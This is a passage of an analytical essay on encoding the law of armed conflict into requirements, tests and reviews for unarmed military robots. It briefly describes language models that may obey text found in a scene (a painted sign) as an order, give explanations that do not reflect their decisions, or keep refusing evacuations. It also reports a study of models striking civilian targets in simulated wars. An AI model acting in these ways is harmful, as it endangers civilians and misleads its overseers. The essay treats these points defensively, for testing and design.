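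A lawyer might argue that someone who surrenders to an unarmed robot isn't yet in anyone's power, since the robot can't stop them from walking away. If so, the duties to evacuate or release them don't apply yet, but the ban on attacking them does. A cautious specification would require the same care either way. Before the robot leaves, the operator should point out the safest direction, leave water and a first-aid kit, and warn friendly units not to fire. The soldier may then rejoin the enemy and fight again, but the law doesn't allow an army to kill people because it can't hold them.

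Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from public curiosity, so any of the robot's video that identifies them shouldn't go to the army's press office.

### Telling armies where relief workers are

Relief workers can't count on a distant operator recognising them, so they often report their locations in advance. In Syria, aid organisations emailed forms to the UN's humanitarian coordination office, which passed them unchecked to the warring parties. Some forms contained mistakes, which gave armies an excuse to ignore the rest.

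Some researchers propose letting relief organisations report their locations directly to the AI that armies use for surveillance. The software would check the sender's credentials, compare the location with satellite images and other intelligence, and confirm that the army had received the report. It could also warn relief workers about unexploded munitions nearby. A supply robot carrying shells could use the same locations to plan a route that avoids a food queue.

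Aid organisations have good reason to hesitate because some forces attack them deliberately and would find the data useful. Sharing information with one army's intelligence system could also damage their neutrality. Armies would worry about hackers and false reports, such as a clinic invented to shield a depot. The proposal's supporters argue that the duty to respect and protect relief workers obliges armies to build such a connection or something like it. That goes further than the law, which doesn't prescribe any particular technology. But an army that already has the software would find it hard to justify refusing to load a list of aid convoys.

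The software won't be able to confirm every report. Cloud may hide a convoy from the satellite, or the convoy may have left an hour late. The map should then show the convoy as unconfirmed, and robots should keep their distance from it until someone has checked.

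## Turning legal text into requirements a machine can follow

The legal articles behind a specification differ greatly in how much of their content a machine can test, so the writer should sort them on that basis before choosing how to encode them. For example, a programmer can use a single check to enforce the ban on showing the red cross on a supply robot, but no check can determine whether an army met its duty to take constant care.

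### Four kinds of provision

| Kind | Example for an unarmed system | What an engineer can write |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | Never show the emblem on a supply robot | A check that blocks the action |
| Condition of status | A robot is a medical transport only while its side assigns it to medical work alone | A record with a name, a start and an end, which the software looks up |
| Positive duty | Search for and collect the wounded | A trigger, a task, a deadline, and someone to alert if the task fails |
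| Open-ended standard | Keep the danger to civilians on a supply route as low as is feasible | A question for a person, or a value that a person set beforehand |

A robot can obey most prohibitions by doing nothing, but positive duties require it to act. A robot that switches itself off beside a casualty, for example, breaks no prohibition but fails to help. The treaties also rarely set deadlines. Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires a search for the wounded "without delay", so an army has to decide for itself whether its software must alert the medics within ten seconds or ten minutes.

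Someone has to decide whether a condition of status is met before software can look up the answer, even though such conditions look like plain facts. Many articles also mix several kinds of requirement. Article 15 combines a positive duty to collect the wounded with an open-ended standard, "all possible measures", so the engineer should split it into parts.

Governments that have tried to publish their laws as code have mostly chosen laws that are easier to encode. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists examples since 2018 from New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia, including parts of French tax law and a gaming regulation in New South Wales. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. The Geneva Conventions would be harder to encode because, unlike tax codes, they contain very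 few numbers.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Even a numerical rule leaves room for disagreement. In 2013 Lisa Shay and colleagues, from the US military academy at West Point and Samford University, presented an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes how a sensor recorded a car's speed over a commute of about an hour. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

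The programmers were third-year computer science students and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers asked some to enforce the letter of the law and others to enforce its intent. Another group received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

The speed-enforcement programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) gives figures for a 66-minute drive under a limit of 55 miles per hour. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than ten miles per hour. The group enforcing the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, and the group enforcing its intent issued one.

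Those two groups had different instructions, so the gap between 498 and 1 overstates how much programmers diverge when given the same task. The students also had no legal training, but the choices they faced would have been hard for a lawyer too. They had to decide whether ten consecutive readings above the limit were ten offences or one, whether a longer offence was a worse one, and how much speeding to tolerate. Some tolerance seemed fair, because the car exceeded the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

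A rule that a robot must slow to walking pace within ten metres of a person raises similar questions. The programmer has to decide whether one reading of 9.8 metres is enough to trigger the rule if the sensor can be half a metre out, and whether someone behind a garden wall counts. A police officer can overlook a trivial offence after seeing it, but an algorithm requires people to make all the contextual decisions in advance, as the 2015 article *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* points out.

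Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers warned against leaving such decisions to outside contractors, because small details changed the results so much that someone with authority to make rules needed to settle them. The researchers also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

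### Vetoes and rules with exceptions

The five main methods of encoding legal rules differ in what they take as input and in who sets the values.

| Method | First built for | Input | Who sets the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | Targeting | A proposed action and the facts the sensors report | Whoever writes the constraints |
| Rules with exceptions | Civil law, such as nationality | Facts about the case | Drafters, who also rank the rules |
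| Learned perception with explicit tests | Targeting | Intelligence, possible actions and their predicted results | Commanders set thresholds; experts or labellers score harm and advantage |
| Instructions to a language model | General use | A rule in words and a description of the case | The writer of the instructions and, indirectly, the model's developer |
| Paired clauses | AI agents in business, later extended to defence | A proposed act, the current clauses and stored records | The officer who approves the mission plan |

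The best-known veto is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots in the late 2000s. It sat between the weapon and the software that proposed firing it. The robot could fire only if no prohibition applied and at least one of its orders required it to use force. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes Arkin's approach as purely knowledge-based, with no mechanism for connecting it to software that learns from data. A veto also depends on the facts it receives, so a rule against driving into pedestrians does not protect a pedestrian the camera misses.

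Vetoes work very well for flat prohibitions on unarmed machines, but each one needs a fallback action. A weapon that doesn't fire is usually doing the safest thing available, while a supply robot that doesn't move may be leaving a load of shells outside a school. Fallbacks can also conflict, for instance when a robot should back away from a crowd but a child is standing behind it, so someone has to rank them in advance.

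Simple vetoes also work poorly for rules with exceptions, such as the rule that a misused medical vehicle loses its protection only after a warning. As Blycha and colleagues recount, Sergot and Kowalski wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, showing that a computer can handle such layered rules. Catala, a newer programming language, puts each piece of code beside the legal text it implements so that lawyers can compare the two.

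The drafters of such a program must decide which rule takes priority when two conflict, and they can forget an exception. A less obvious danger is that many logic programs treat anything they can't prove as false. That is reasonable for a nationality claim, where applicants have to supply their own papers. But a robot running such a program can treat the absence of a misuse report as meaning that no misuse has occurred, even if jamming blocked the report.

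Orders can also change while a robot is out of contact. If the robot loses its link at 13:00 and headquarters closes a road at 14:00, an investigator will need to know which order was in force and which version the robot was using. Blycha and colleagues want legal records to include both.

### Learned perception with explicit tests

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers built their framework around the steps that NATO commanders follow when choosing targets. It would work like this:

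1. The software lists the possible attacks and removes any aimed directly at unlawful targets.
2. It predicts the results of each remaining attack and how likely each result is.
3. It gives each result a score for military advantage and another for harm to civilians, multiplies the scores by the probabilities, and adds them up.
4. Explicit formulas test each attack against the law and the commander's goals.
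5. The software ranks the attacks that pass every test by military advantage.

The early steps can use machine learning, but the tests in step 4 are written out so that people can inspect them. An earlier version, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, writes proportionality as:

harm ÷ advantage ≤ *p*

Here *p* is the point at which harm becomes excessive. Neither paper gives it a value. The commander expresses the operation's goals as minimum scores. The scores come either from a formula or from a model trained on results people labelled with numbers.

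Zurek and colleagues consider this scoring the hardest part, technically and morally. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but it is much less clear how destroying a museum and its art compares with destroying a hotel that has civilians inside. Commanders who had to choose couldn't explain exactly how they weighed the two. Training a model on labelled examples hands part of this judgement to whoever labelled them.

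The formulas are also open to dispute. Article 57(3), on choosing the target that endangers civilians least, applies when the targets offer a "similar" military advantage. Kwik and colleagues wrote "similar" as approximately equal, without saying how close the scores must be. The same three researchers later wrote it as exactly equal. Under that version, the rule would not apply to two targets scoring 7.31 and 7.32, so both would pass, however many more civilians one endangered. Because these specialists had studied the article closely, their two versions are arguably better evidence than the students' tickets that a coder has to add something to the law.

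Reusing a targeting formula for supply can also lead to bad choices. To minimise harm, the framework selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose an army measures advantage in tonnes delivered. A large robot carries 1.5 tonnes with 0.2 expected civilian exposures, or 0.13 per tonne. A small one carries 0.25 tonnes with 0.05 expected exposures, or 0.2 per tonne. The formula selects the large robot, with four times the expected civilian exposures, even if the platoon needs only the 0.25 tonnes that the small one can carry. A supply planner should first fix the amount needed, then look for the least dangerous way to deliver it.

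The division between perception and rules carries over much better than the formulas do. Learned software can estimate how far away a pedestrian is, and a written rule can set the robot's speed at that distance. Testers can then measure the software's errors statistically, while lawyers and engineers check the rule's logic. The requirement to pass every test separately is also worth keeping, because it means the urgency of a delivery can't make up for breaking a prohibition.

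### Language models and paired clauses

An army could also give a language model its instructions in ordinary words, such as "don't wait near houses longer than you need to", along with the mission plan and a description of the scene. The model can apply an open-ended standard without a formula and handle things nobody thought to list, such as a surrender written on cardboard.

The writer of the instructions doesn't fully control how a model interprets them. The model's training affects how long it considers "longer than you need to" to be, so two brigades using identical instructions with different models could have robots that behave differently. The same model may also answer the same question differently on another run. It may treat text in the scene as an order, such as a painted sign that reads "all vehicles stop here". The model can explain its decision, but the explanation may not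 describe what produced the decision.

Surrounding the model with fixed rules reduces some of these problems. Blycha and colleagues cite a study of ten models in which an outer layer of rules greatly narrowed the differences in how often the models refused requests. Their own proposal lets a learned component refuse an action or refer it to a person, but never permit something the fixed rules forbid. That limit is sensible for prohibitions, but for positive duties too much caution can be as bad as too little, because a model that keeps refusing evacuations leaves people in the field. The proposal therefore also limits how far the component may restrict what the system does.

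This proposal is part of the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026. Its drafters write obligations in ordinary legal language and can pair any of them with a clause that a machine can check. The clause need not mean the same thing as the legal text. In one AULA example, the legal text requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", while the paired clause requires it to call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

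AULA keeps the ordinary meaning of the legal sentence, and a court can still apply it afterwards. It doesn't try to reduce "reasonable" to a formula, which critics of coding the law usually say is impossible. Where a legal sentence has a paired clause, the machine follows that clause. Otherwise, a person or model that the drafters have named normally assesses the act against the legal sentence. The drafters can add the same check to a paired clause. The system then allows the act, denies it, refers it to a responsible person, or forwards it to a central system for a decision.

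In defence, the mission plan replaces the contract. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and adds machine-checkable rules to its paragraphs, and the officer who approves the plan is on record as having set its limits. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with an unarmed drone on a fictional search-and-rescue mission in the mountains. An onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against some of the clauses, even when the communications link is down. The drone's authority to act ends at the limits set in the plan.

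AULA was not designed mainly for targeting, and it leaves judgements about distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. Most of it therefore applies directly to supply and medical robots. The AULA paper accepts that the clauses don't constrain anything they omit, that poor drafting can do more harm than good, and that people who receive too many requests for approval may stop reading them. A robot also can't refer a question to a person if the radio is jammed, so each clause needs a default like the one for cinema tickets. Simulations to measure how much harm AULA prevents are under way, but no figures have been published yet.

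### One rule in full

Whether a robot may show the emblem on a particular trip involves prohibitions, status and exceptions, so it is a fair test of encoding legal text. The encoded rule below uses the conditions for medical assignment set out earlier and adds some army policy. Terms in capitals need a human decision.

```
1. No ASSIGNMENT record on the robot              -> ask
   No COMPETENT AUTHORITY signed it               -> no
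   It isn't medical only, or ends before the trip -> no

2. The authority refused CONSENT to the emblem    -> no
   The consent field is blank                     -> ask

3. SUSPENSION list is older than the AGE LIMIT    -> ask
   The robot is on the list                       -> no

4. For each person or item aboard:
     PATIENT                                      -> next
     MEDICAL OR RELIGIOUS STAFF                   -> next
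     MEDICAL SUPPLIES or equipment                -> next
     small arms or ammunition TAKEN FROM THE
       WOUNDED and not yet handed in              -> next
     identity or origin unknown                   -> ask
     anything else                                -> no

5. If the enemy has sent a warning of misuse:
     tell the authority; leave the emblem as it is
     authority finds a HARMFUL ACT                -> end it; no
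     authority finds none                         -> go to 6
     no finding by the DEADLINE                   -> no

6. An ORDER TO HIDE the emblem applies here       -> no

7. Otherwise                                      -> yes
```

The software works down the list and stops at the first answer. It does this before every departure, and again if the load changes or a warning arrives. "No" means the emblem stays covered. "Ask" means it stays covered while the authority considers the question, and then the software starts again from the top.

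The emblem stays covered by default because showing it is optional, and showing it without the right to is misuse. But if the enemy would have spared a marked robot, a patient can die because the authority replied too slowly, so the authority needs someone on call whenever robots are out.

Suppose an evacuation robot leaves on 6 October carrying only blood and dressings, which are both medical supplies. The army's medical command has assigned it to medical work for the whole month and agreed to its use of the emblem. The suspension list is two hours old and doesn't include this robot. There is no warning and no order to hide the emblem. The robot may therefore display the emblem.

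The robot returns with a wounded soldier, and the medic who loaded it reports two rifle magazines on the deck. A medical vehicle may not carry ammunition, but Article 22 of the First Geneva Convention allows small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded and not yet handed to the proper service. The medic took one magazine from the patient's vest, so that one is allowed. Nobody knows where the other came from, so the check returns "ask". The medic can save time by removing the second magazine and running the check again, which then returns "yes".

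If the programmer had put "any ammunition: no" at the top of step 4, the robot would have covered its emblem because of the patient's own magazine. Choosing the order of these lines is therefore a legal decision, although it looks like a layout choice in the code.

In the missing-data case, jamming has kept the robot from updating its suspension list for 40 hours, and the list's age limit is 24 hours. Everything else is in order. The software's answer is "ask", but the question can't get through, so the robot travels with its emblem covered. Without the age limit, the software would have searched the old list, found no suspension and shown the emblem, even if the authority had suspended the robot the day before for carrying mortar fuses.

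### Filling in the capitals

This short rule contains twelve terms that need a human decision. Somebody can settle most of them before the robot moves:

| When people decide | Terms |
|---|---|
| Before deployment, in operating procedures | COMPETENT AUTHORITY, AGE LIMIT, MEDICAL SUPPLIES |
| Before the trip, in orders and personnel records | ASSIGNMENT, CONSENT, SUSPENSION, MEDICAL OR RELIGIOUS STAFF, ORDER TO HIDE |
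| During the trip | PATIENT, TAKEN FROM THE WOUNDED, HARMFUL ACT, DEADLINE |

Recurring questions are best answered in operating procedures. A loader shouldn't have to decide on the spot whether diesel for an aid post's generator counts as medical supplies. The medical service can take legal advice and decide in advance whether to include it on a list of such supplies. The enemy's warning normally sets a deadline, but the procedures should supply a default for warnings that don't.

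Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how its members may use force. An unarmed robot can't fire, but its operator may be able to call in an armed drone or jam an attacker's radio, and the rules of engagement should cover both. The rules may be stricter than the law but can't permit anything it forbids.

An operation order can then deal with the open-ended standards in the way AULA suggests. Take the sentence "Keep the danger to civilians on the northern route as low as is feasible." A planner might pair it with the stopping limit suggested earlier for loaded robots, written as a clause and again with invented figures:

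- **Condition:** the robot is loaded and within 400 metres of an inhabited building.
- **Forbidden:** stopping for more than ten minutes.
- **Notice:** the robot alerts the duty officer after five minutes. If nobody replies within two more, it moves to its next waiting place, provided the way is clear.

A robot could comply with this clause on each of forty runs in one night and still keep ambulances away from the clinic until morning, because the clause doesn't limit total traffic. Each trip would look lawful in the log. To judge whether the force took constant care, a commander therefore has to go back to the original legal text and ask what else was feasible.

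Commanders must fill some gaps with a number, such as how many lost robots count as much as one exposed civilian in route planning. The software should let each level of command tighten the settings it receives from above but not loosen them, much as AULA lets every delegation narrow an agent's authority but never widen it. A brigade commander could then give civilians more weight than the ministry's minimum, but the software would reject a lower figure and record the attempt. The software would have no setting for showing the emblem on a supply robot.

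## Testing the machine and reviewing it before use

Even if an army encodes every rule correctly, its robot can run people over when mud covers the camera or a jammer cuts the link. The army needs to find such faults before it uses the robot near civilians. International law requires a legal review of new weapons, but that duty covers unarmed machines only partly, if at all.

### The duty to review new weapons

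Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Roughly, a means is equipment for fighting and a method is a way of using it. The article doesn't prescribe how the state should make this determination.

A stretcher robot seems to fall outside this duty because it injures nobody when it works as intended. A lawyer could reply that the drafters must have added the word "means" to cover more than weapons, and that a robot feeding shells to a mortar is a means of warfare. But on that reading, every army lorry and radio would need a review too.

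Stock-planning software is a harder case. Suppose it sends all the guided shells to one brigade to save lorry trips, so a battery beside a town has only unguided ones. When the battery attacks, its commander must choose the feasible weapon that endangers civilians least, but the guided shells are 60 kilometres away. The software limited the commander's choice of weapons even though it did not choose the target.

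In its 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC treats review as a legal requirement for AI that forms part of a weapon or influences how forces use weapons. It also wants states to review decision-making software that enables cyber operations or forms part of detention operations. It recommends that states consider reviewing all decision-support software involved in using force or detaining people, at least as good practice. Its advice on legal reviews doesn't extend to logistics software.

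The ICRC's list therefore doesn't cover software that counts blankets or a robot that carries only casualties. It arguably covers the shell planner, and it probably covers software that decides when to move prisoners, because that software is part of detention.

Article 1, which all four Geneva Conventions share, gives some support for wider reviews. It obliges states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them, and the ICRC cites it in support of such reviews. An army can hardly be confident that its medical robots comply if no lawyer has reviewed them. As a matter of policy, it should give every unarmed system a short legal review, which could use the eight questions for sorting the rules as its form. The most useful result would be a list of unlawful uses that engineers can turn into prohibitions, such as carrying mortar bombs under the red cross. The lawyer should review the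 system again whenever someone finds a new use for it, such as passing its camera feed to the artillery.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, whether a person or software drives them, and autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. The directive's purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target. The exclusion fits that purpose, because an accident such as a supply robot running over a child isn't an engagement.

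The 2023 text may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026, but in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. In July people still disagreed about how much to change, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured the lighter option. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the department treat the software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the directive might cover an unarmed supply robot if its camera sends images to an artillery battery. Anyone designing for American forces should check which edition is in force and read its exclusions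 first.

Other American policies do cover unarmed systems. The memorandum requires national security agencies to test all the AI they adopt, armed or not, and to make sure they can control it. The department's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, require each AI capability to have a defined use, testing within that use for as long as it is in service, and a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. These principles may change too, since Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon order that implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. For hardware, Military Standard 882E requires engineers to rank each hazard by severity and probability, and an official to accept whatever risk remains. Draft legislation in the U.S. Senate (2026) would sort the department's AI capabilities, with some exemptions, by how much human judgement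 they need to limit danger to its personnel and to civilians. In Britain, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons.

It is hard to test a machine against such general principles. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, note that organisations often struggle to put them into practice. Their examples include a health-care program that recommended which patients should get extra help. It processed millions of Americans and put Black patients at a substantial disadvantage relative to white patients. They call it very similar to a military tool that predicts which service members may soon be unfit to deploy. Neither program would have been subject to a weapons review.

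### From requirements to trials

A test plan should start from the specification. For each requirement, testers need at least one scenario that clearly triggers it, one that falls just short and one with information missing. If nobody can write a scenario for a requirement, engineers can't build to it either. One suggested requirement bans a loaded robot from stopping for more than ten minutes within 400 metres of an inhabited building. Testers could make the robot stop 300 metres from a farmhouse, then 410 metres away, then beside a house that the map marks as neither inhabited nor empty.

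Tests of positive duties need scenarios in which doing nothing counts as a failure, such as one where a robot passes a casualty its operator hasn't noticed. The uniform-swap test for triage software belongs in this part of the plan.

Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain, a full load and a weak communications link, give 1,024 combinations, far too many to stage with real vehicles, so the next step is simulation. The ICRC recommends simulating how civilians behave and react, how the enemy might deceive the system, and how users are likely to handle it. Simulations should therefore include children running after the robot, and a real operator should control it late in a shift while also supervising a second robot.

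Field trials then show whether the simulator was accurate. If the simulated camera detects a crouching person at 30 metres, but the real camera does so only at 18 metres on a wet evening, the testers must correct the simulator and repeat every run that depended on the wrong distance. Users should also know which functions have worked only in simulation.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot meets a pedestrian dummy 1,000 times and never hits it. If its true chance of failing is *p* per run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, roughly 3 divided by *n*.

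| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A thousand clean runs is a small test compared with the 31,398 supply and evacuation trips that Ukraine's robots made in October 2026. A failure rate of 0.3% per trip would have meant about 94 accidents that month, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have meant about three. Showing that a robot fails no more than once in 10,000 trips would take almost as many test runs as the trips the whole fleet made that month. A single failure during testing would raise the number of runs needed to about 47,000.

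The formula also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real service. If only 50 of the 1,000 took place at night, testers can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6% in the dark. A thousand passes of the same dummy on one sunny afternoon show little about how the robot behaves in other conditions. A computer can simulate 30,000 runs overnight, but how much they show depends on how accurate the simulator is.

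Adding a second safeguard that works differently, such as a bumper that cuts the motor on contact at walking pace, can reduce the number of runs needed. If the camera and the bumper each passed 1,000 runs and their failures were independent, the rate at which both fail would be around 1 in 100,000. Testers have to check that the failures are independent, because packed snow could disable both.

Some requirements can have less demanding targets than others. A robot can be allowed a 3% chance of arriving late, but not a 3% chance of driving into someone. The law of armed conflict does not specify an acceptable failure rate, so an official has to set one for each requirement and sign it before the trials start. An official who set the rate afterwards could too easily choose the one the robot achieved.

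### Jamming, deception and lost links

These calculations don't work against an enemy who looks for weak spots. If a strip of reflective tape makes the robot detect a ditch that isn't there, the problem may never have come up in 30,000 runs, but an enemy who discovers it will use it every day. The army therefore needs separate trials in which a team that knows the design tries to defeat the robot.

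Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes, and it would be sensible to borrow that list for testing. The team could send false satellite signals so that a robot outside a school calculates that it is in a field, forge a medical signal, or transmit a fake order to land. The robot can still pass if it loses its load or arrives hours late, but it fails if it endangers someone it should have avoided.

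Testers should run a separate series of tests for lost links. On a ten-kilometre route, they might cut the link at 200 points, one every 50 metres, to see whether the robot reaches a waiting place or stops where it should. They should then repeat the series with a link that keeps dropping and returning, which can be worse than losing it completely because control may pass back and forth between the operator and the software. They should also test the operator's screen, because a frozen picture of an empty road is dangerous if it looks live.

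### Testing again after an update

The ICRC recommends retesting decision-support software when its intended use changes, when a modification alters what it does, and when it performs worse in the field than expected. For weapons, the Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that changes haven't degraded critical safety features. Each new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

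A set of states and the transitions between them is a good model for a supply robot. With six states, such as driving, waiting and reversing, the robot has up to 30 transitions. A seventh state, for leading a surrendering soldier to safety, adds up to 12 more. For example, the robot might switch from leading the soldier to reversing while the soldier is right behind it.

Strictly speaking, after a software update, 30,000 clean runs are evidence only about the old version. An army at war can't repeat them all every time it patches a fault, and delay can do harm if the patch defeats a new kind of jamming. A workable compromise is to run every stored scenario in simulation for each update and repeat field trials for anything the update could affect. Engineers can also keep the software that detects people separate from the rest, so that a new radio setting doesn't affect it.

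### Language models in a simulated war

Planning software built on a language model needs more testing than a count of collisions, since its mistakes may emerge over a long series of decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in 90 simulated air wars. In each war, one model played six fictional nations over 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions a turn from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The crisis was the same in every war except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

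Two of the four measures counted strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on dual-use targets, such as power stations and bridges. The other two estimated the average and the worst civilian harm from those strikes. Drinkall gave each type of target a casualty figure based on three past attacks. The figures ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Wars with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per war | Dual-use strikes per war |
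|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Even LLaMA's strikes on civilian targets were only about 1.4% of the total, since the six nations took up to 252 actions per war. But deliberately bombing a refugee camp is unlawful however rarely it happens. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, and the models didn't differ significantly in how many they chose. The region made little difference. Average expected casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

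Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison. With only 30 wars per model, even a model that committed no breaches could plausibly have a true breach rate of nearly 10%. All three models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how the models an army would install in 2026 would behave.

The experiment measured only choices about targets, so it can't show how often a model would leave a hospital without fuel. The findings more likely to apply to unarmed systems are that models given the same task can behave very differently, and that their choices may get worse as a crisis goes on. An army should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, and do so over weeks of simulated decisions rather than just one.

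Drinkall's design would be easy to adapt. A stock planner could divide diesel between brigades and a civilian hospital for 14 simulated days while tankers arrive late and commanders plead for more. Testers would count how often the planner drew on the hospital's reserve without approval, which is always a failure. They would also add up the hours of power the hospital lost through decisions the planner was allowed to make. Logistics officers should work through the same 14 days for comparison.

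### What the log must record

Trials end when the robot enters service, but evidence keeps arriving if somebody records it. An accident investigator would need at least the following:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The software, map and orders on board | Whether the robot was using what headquarters had approved |
| Raw sensor data from before any collision, alarm or sudden stop | Whether a person was visible, and not merely whether the software noticed one |
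| The state of the link and the picture on the operator's screen | Whether the operator could have stepped in |
| The load and any medical assignment | Whether the robot had specific protection |
| Routes the planner rejected, with their estimated dangers | What else was feasible |
| Warnings, overrides and approvals, with names | Who decided what, and what they knew |

Engineers are likely to overlook the rejected routes, because a normal log contains what a machine did.

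The robot may burn or fall into enemy hands, so it should encrypt its log and send short extracts back whenever it has a link. Staff should also look for patterns across many trips, because if they open the logs only after a death, they will miss problems such as the robot repeatedly braking too late on an empty road. The ICRC recommends timely reviews after each use of decision-support software, covering its effect on civilians and how people responded to its advice. It also recommends a procedure for suspending the software until someone has fixed any serious problem.

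### Who answers for a fault

If a robot driving through a village at 20 kilometres an hour hits and kills a child, who is held responsible depends largely on what the robot's log contains.

If the operator saw a warning and overrode it to save time, criminal law on negligent killing could apply, in a military or civilian court. A war crime is less likely, since it generally requires intent or at least recklessness.

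If the commander ordered that speed after learning that the camera's range was too short for it, the commander has probably failed to take constant care. It is no defence that the software was driving. Under the American AI principles, personnel likewise remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.

Software's unpredictability isn't much of an excuse either. Blycha and colleagues, writing mainly about civil liability, argue that accidents with AI agents are now well enough known for an organisation to foresee that its own agent may exceed its instructions. They cite a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision that rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

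The fault may instead lie in an update that halved the camera's range. The developer could owe damages for breach of contract or for a defective product, but American law often protects military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. So if the army approved a specification that left out night driving, and the robot met it, the army may well bear responsibility for the omission.

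The state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A ministry that skipped the night trials to save money could make its state responsible in this way. But if everyone took all feasible care and the child died anyway, there was no violation and the law of armed conflict gives the family no claim, though an army can still choose to pay them.

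In the United States, the White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault therefore can't switch the robots off itself and has to warn the department, which decides whether to ground them. The log should also include the time of that warning.

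## Whether the law is enough as a specification

An army may have to answer for whatever its specification omits, so a writer who takes every requirement from the law of armed conflict needs to know what that law leaves out. The case for relying on the law is strong, but it faces at least six serious objections, some of which have better replies than others.

### What the law offers

The people who use the robot must obey the law even if the specification leaves it out. A medic who lets software move friendly soldiers up the treatment list because of their side breaks Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention. If the specification were built on some other standard, operators might have to choose under fire between following the machine and obeying the law.

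The enemy must obey the same law and can read the same text. If an army invented its own marking for evacuation robots, such as a green stripe, an enemy pilot would have no reason to know what it meant and no duty to respect it.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, compare law with moral principles as a limit on AI systems that act for people. They argue that democratically enacted laws are more legitimate, that laws come from a small set of recognised texts and tend to contain clearer prohibitions, and that legal systems have ways to settle disputes about them. Some of these advantages apply to treaties on war better than others. Many of the governments that joined the Geneva Conventions weren't democracies, so the treaties get their legitimacy from the consent of every state, including likely enemies, which is arguably worth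 more on a battlefield than democratic enactment. The treaties do less well on settling disputes, since lawyers still disagree about whether constant care is a separate duty nearly fifty years after states adopted Protocol I. But some of the prohibitions are very clear, such as the ban on showing the red cross on a supply robot.

Requirements based on law are also harder to waive when officials want to move quickly. The January AI strategy of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that no statute imposes (Department of War, 2026). A treaty isn't a statute, but an office inside a ministry can't release the state from a treaty. The board could waive an internal rule that robots need night trials, but not the ban on misusing the red cross emblem.

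### The law addresses people

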